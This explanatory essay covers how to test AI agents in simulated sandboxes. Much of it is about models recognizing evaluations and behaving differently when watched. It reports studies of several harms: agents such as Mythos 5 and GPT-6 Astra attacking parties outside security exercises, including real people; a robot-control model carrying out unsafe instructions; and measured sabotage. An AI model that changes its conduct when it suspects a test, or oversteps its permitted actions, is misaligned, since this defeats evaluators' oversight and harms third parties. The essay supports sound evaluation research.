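The lamp trials show that the same simulated pass can be right for one question and wrong for another. A score can also change just because of when it is measured. Zhan and colleagues cite a SimuHome test in which waiting three seconds before grading raised an agent's success rate on changes to lights from 44% to 62%.

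A tester can grade several outcomes and report them separately. For the shop, these might be whether the payment company accepted the refund, whether the money arrived, and whether the customer complained again. Some outcomes, such as disputed charges, happen too late for any trial to record, so only the shop's real records can show whether the quick measurements predicted them.

### How well models recognize tests

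An agent that can distinguish a sandbox from real use can behave differently in each. In *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), 12 models read 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and judged which were which. Each model's score, its AUROC, is the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones.

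Such figures depend on which real transcripts are used for comparison. Every model judged real transcripts from Claude Opus 4.5 as more natural than those from other models, so a benchmark that mixes transcripts from different models can partly measure which model wrote them.

Williams and colleagues found a larger difference, with GPT-5.2 classifying 98.9 to 100% of ordinary test transcripts as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. Its reasoning often relied on the format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution.py". It classified tests built from real conversations as tests at a rate within 2.6 times that for real conversations.

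Small errors can also reveal to an agent that it is in a simulation. In *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026), agents in a simulated space habitat noticed placeholder names. Two readings also had the same timestamp, which would not happen in real life. After the researchers fixed these faults, the agents stopped describing the habitat as a simulation in their reports, though they may still have suspected it. A sandbox restored from an old snapshot could give similar clues, such as a clock that disagrees with the date on a live website.

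An answer that doesn't mention a test is weak evidence that the model hasn't recognized one. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined the internal activity of six models with publicly available weights. In every model, this activity distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones better than chance. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign of recognition, and the internal activity barely predicted which answers showed one.

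### Does recognition undermine the test?

Evidence that recognizing a test changes a model's behavior comes from experiments that alter this recognition directly. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes strengthening or weakening the internal signals associated with being tested. In one example, strengthening them turned a refusal into compliance with a harmful request. The abstract notes that recognition can affect behavior in either direction, since a model may try to pass the test or decide that nothing real is at stake. In a similar experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, discussed in the FAR.AI talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, suppressing signals related to fake or suspicious content made the model mention tests less often and misbehave more.

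Progress can also be impossible to interpret when models recognize that they are being tested. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) placed eight models in 100 simulated security exercises and measured how often each tried to attack parties outside the exercise. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, its successor Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, and Opus 5.5 in none. But Mythos 5 mentioned a possible test of its alignment in only 2% of runs, and the newer models mentioned one much more often. The researchers could not tell whether the newer models were safer or only better at recognizing the test. According to Heidari and colleagues, an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of one frontier model for this reason.

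Others argue that the effect is often small and that testers can measure it. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Sheshadri and colleagues that looked for a compliance gap, a difference in how often models obey requests when they believe they are being observed and when they don't. Only five of 25 models had a gap above 1%. In *SayDo* (2026), a test of models that control simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others. This is a correlation, and the episodes that raised suspicion may have differed in other ways. In one episode, the model reasoned that the right answer to the test might be to refuse, but it carried out the unsafe instruction.

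Testers with access to a model's internals can also try to reverse the effect of testing on its behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes work by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to act differently in tests and then adjusted its internal activity until it behaved in a test as it did with users. They could check the result because they already knew what the hidden behaviour was. A tester who adjusts an ordinary model doesn't know this in advance, so can't check the result in the same way.

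Without that access, testers can make the sandbox more realistic. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) had a copy of the tested model criticize each simulated message and choose the most convincing version. They showed the model pairs of transcripts, one from a test and one from real use. Sonnet 4.6 ranked the test as more realistic in 26% of pairs, up from 10%, and GPT-5.5 in 6%, up from 1%. If the model could not tell tests from real use, the figure would be 50%. Running the agent in a real harness, such as Claude Code, raised Sonnet 4.6's figure on coding tests from 9% to 21%.

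Making the tests more realistic also made them follow their original instructions less closely. GPT-5.5 misbehaved less in the revised tests, partly because they no longer contained the blunt provocations that had prompted its misbehavior. The other three models misbehaved more.

Both views have good evidence, but they apply best to different tests. Testers can manage recognition in common tasks by copying the tasks from real records. Recognition is much harder to manage in tests of rare and dangerous behaviour, where the request itself is unusual. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that recognition depends more on how plausible the task is than on how realistic the scenario is. An agent that receives a routine refund request has little reason to suspect a test, but one that finds an unguarded key to the shop's entire bank account might well do so, however realistic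 the surrounding files are.

### When a failure is stronger evidence than a pass

A pass supports a prediction about situations that nobody tested, while a failure can support the smaller claim that the agent is capable of a particular mistake in at least one situation. For example, 300 correct refunds in 300 trials don't prove that the agent never issues a wrong one, but a single wrong refund in those trials would disprove it.

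A failure in the sandbox is strong evidence if the agent could have read the same text and called the same tools in the real system, and those calls would have done the same harm there. Other unrealistic parts of the sandbox then matter little. The failure is weak evidence if the sandbox caused it, such as by running out of memory or returning a reply the real system could not give. Some of the failures ToolEmu reported, for example, did not convince human reviewers.

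If the tester pushed the agent towards a failure, even a genuine one is weak evidence of how often the agent would fail in normal use. Ahlqvist and colleagues cite an audit of Google's Gemini agents in which more realistic environments and fewer nudges to misbehave reduced measured sabotage to almost zero. The original failures showed what the agents could do under pressure, but would have been a poor forecast of how they behave in ordinary work.

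Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misbehaviour as important evidence even when a model says that it is in a simulation. Developers may dismiss such a failure because the agent knew that nothing was real, but an agent can also describe real targets as simulated. Mythos 5 did this in July 2026, when it attacked real people outside the exercise during a security test by the UK AI Security Institute. Järviniemi's team later recreated the situation safely and added up to 16 statements to the agent's notes indicating that its target was real. With all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 runs, although it usually acknowledged, when asked directly, that this would harm a real person.

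The excuse that an agent believed its environment was fake is more plausible when it had good reason to believe so. GPT-6 Astra attacked outsiders in 32% of the simulated exercises, but in 89% of runs it correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated. The attacks still broke the rules of the exercise, but the agent might attack at a different rate in real systems.

A tester can check some of these explanations by adapting Shah's method, which restores a state and lets the agent choose again. If the shop's agent refunds the wrong customer after an odd reply from the mock, the tester corrects that reply before running the new trials. If the wrong refunds continue at a similar rate, the odd reply was not the cause.
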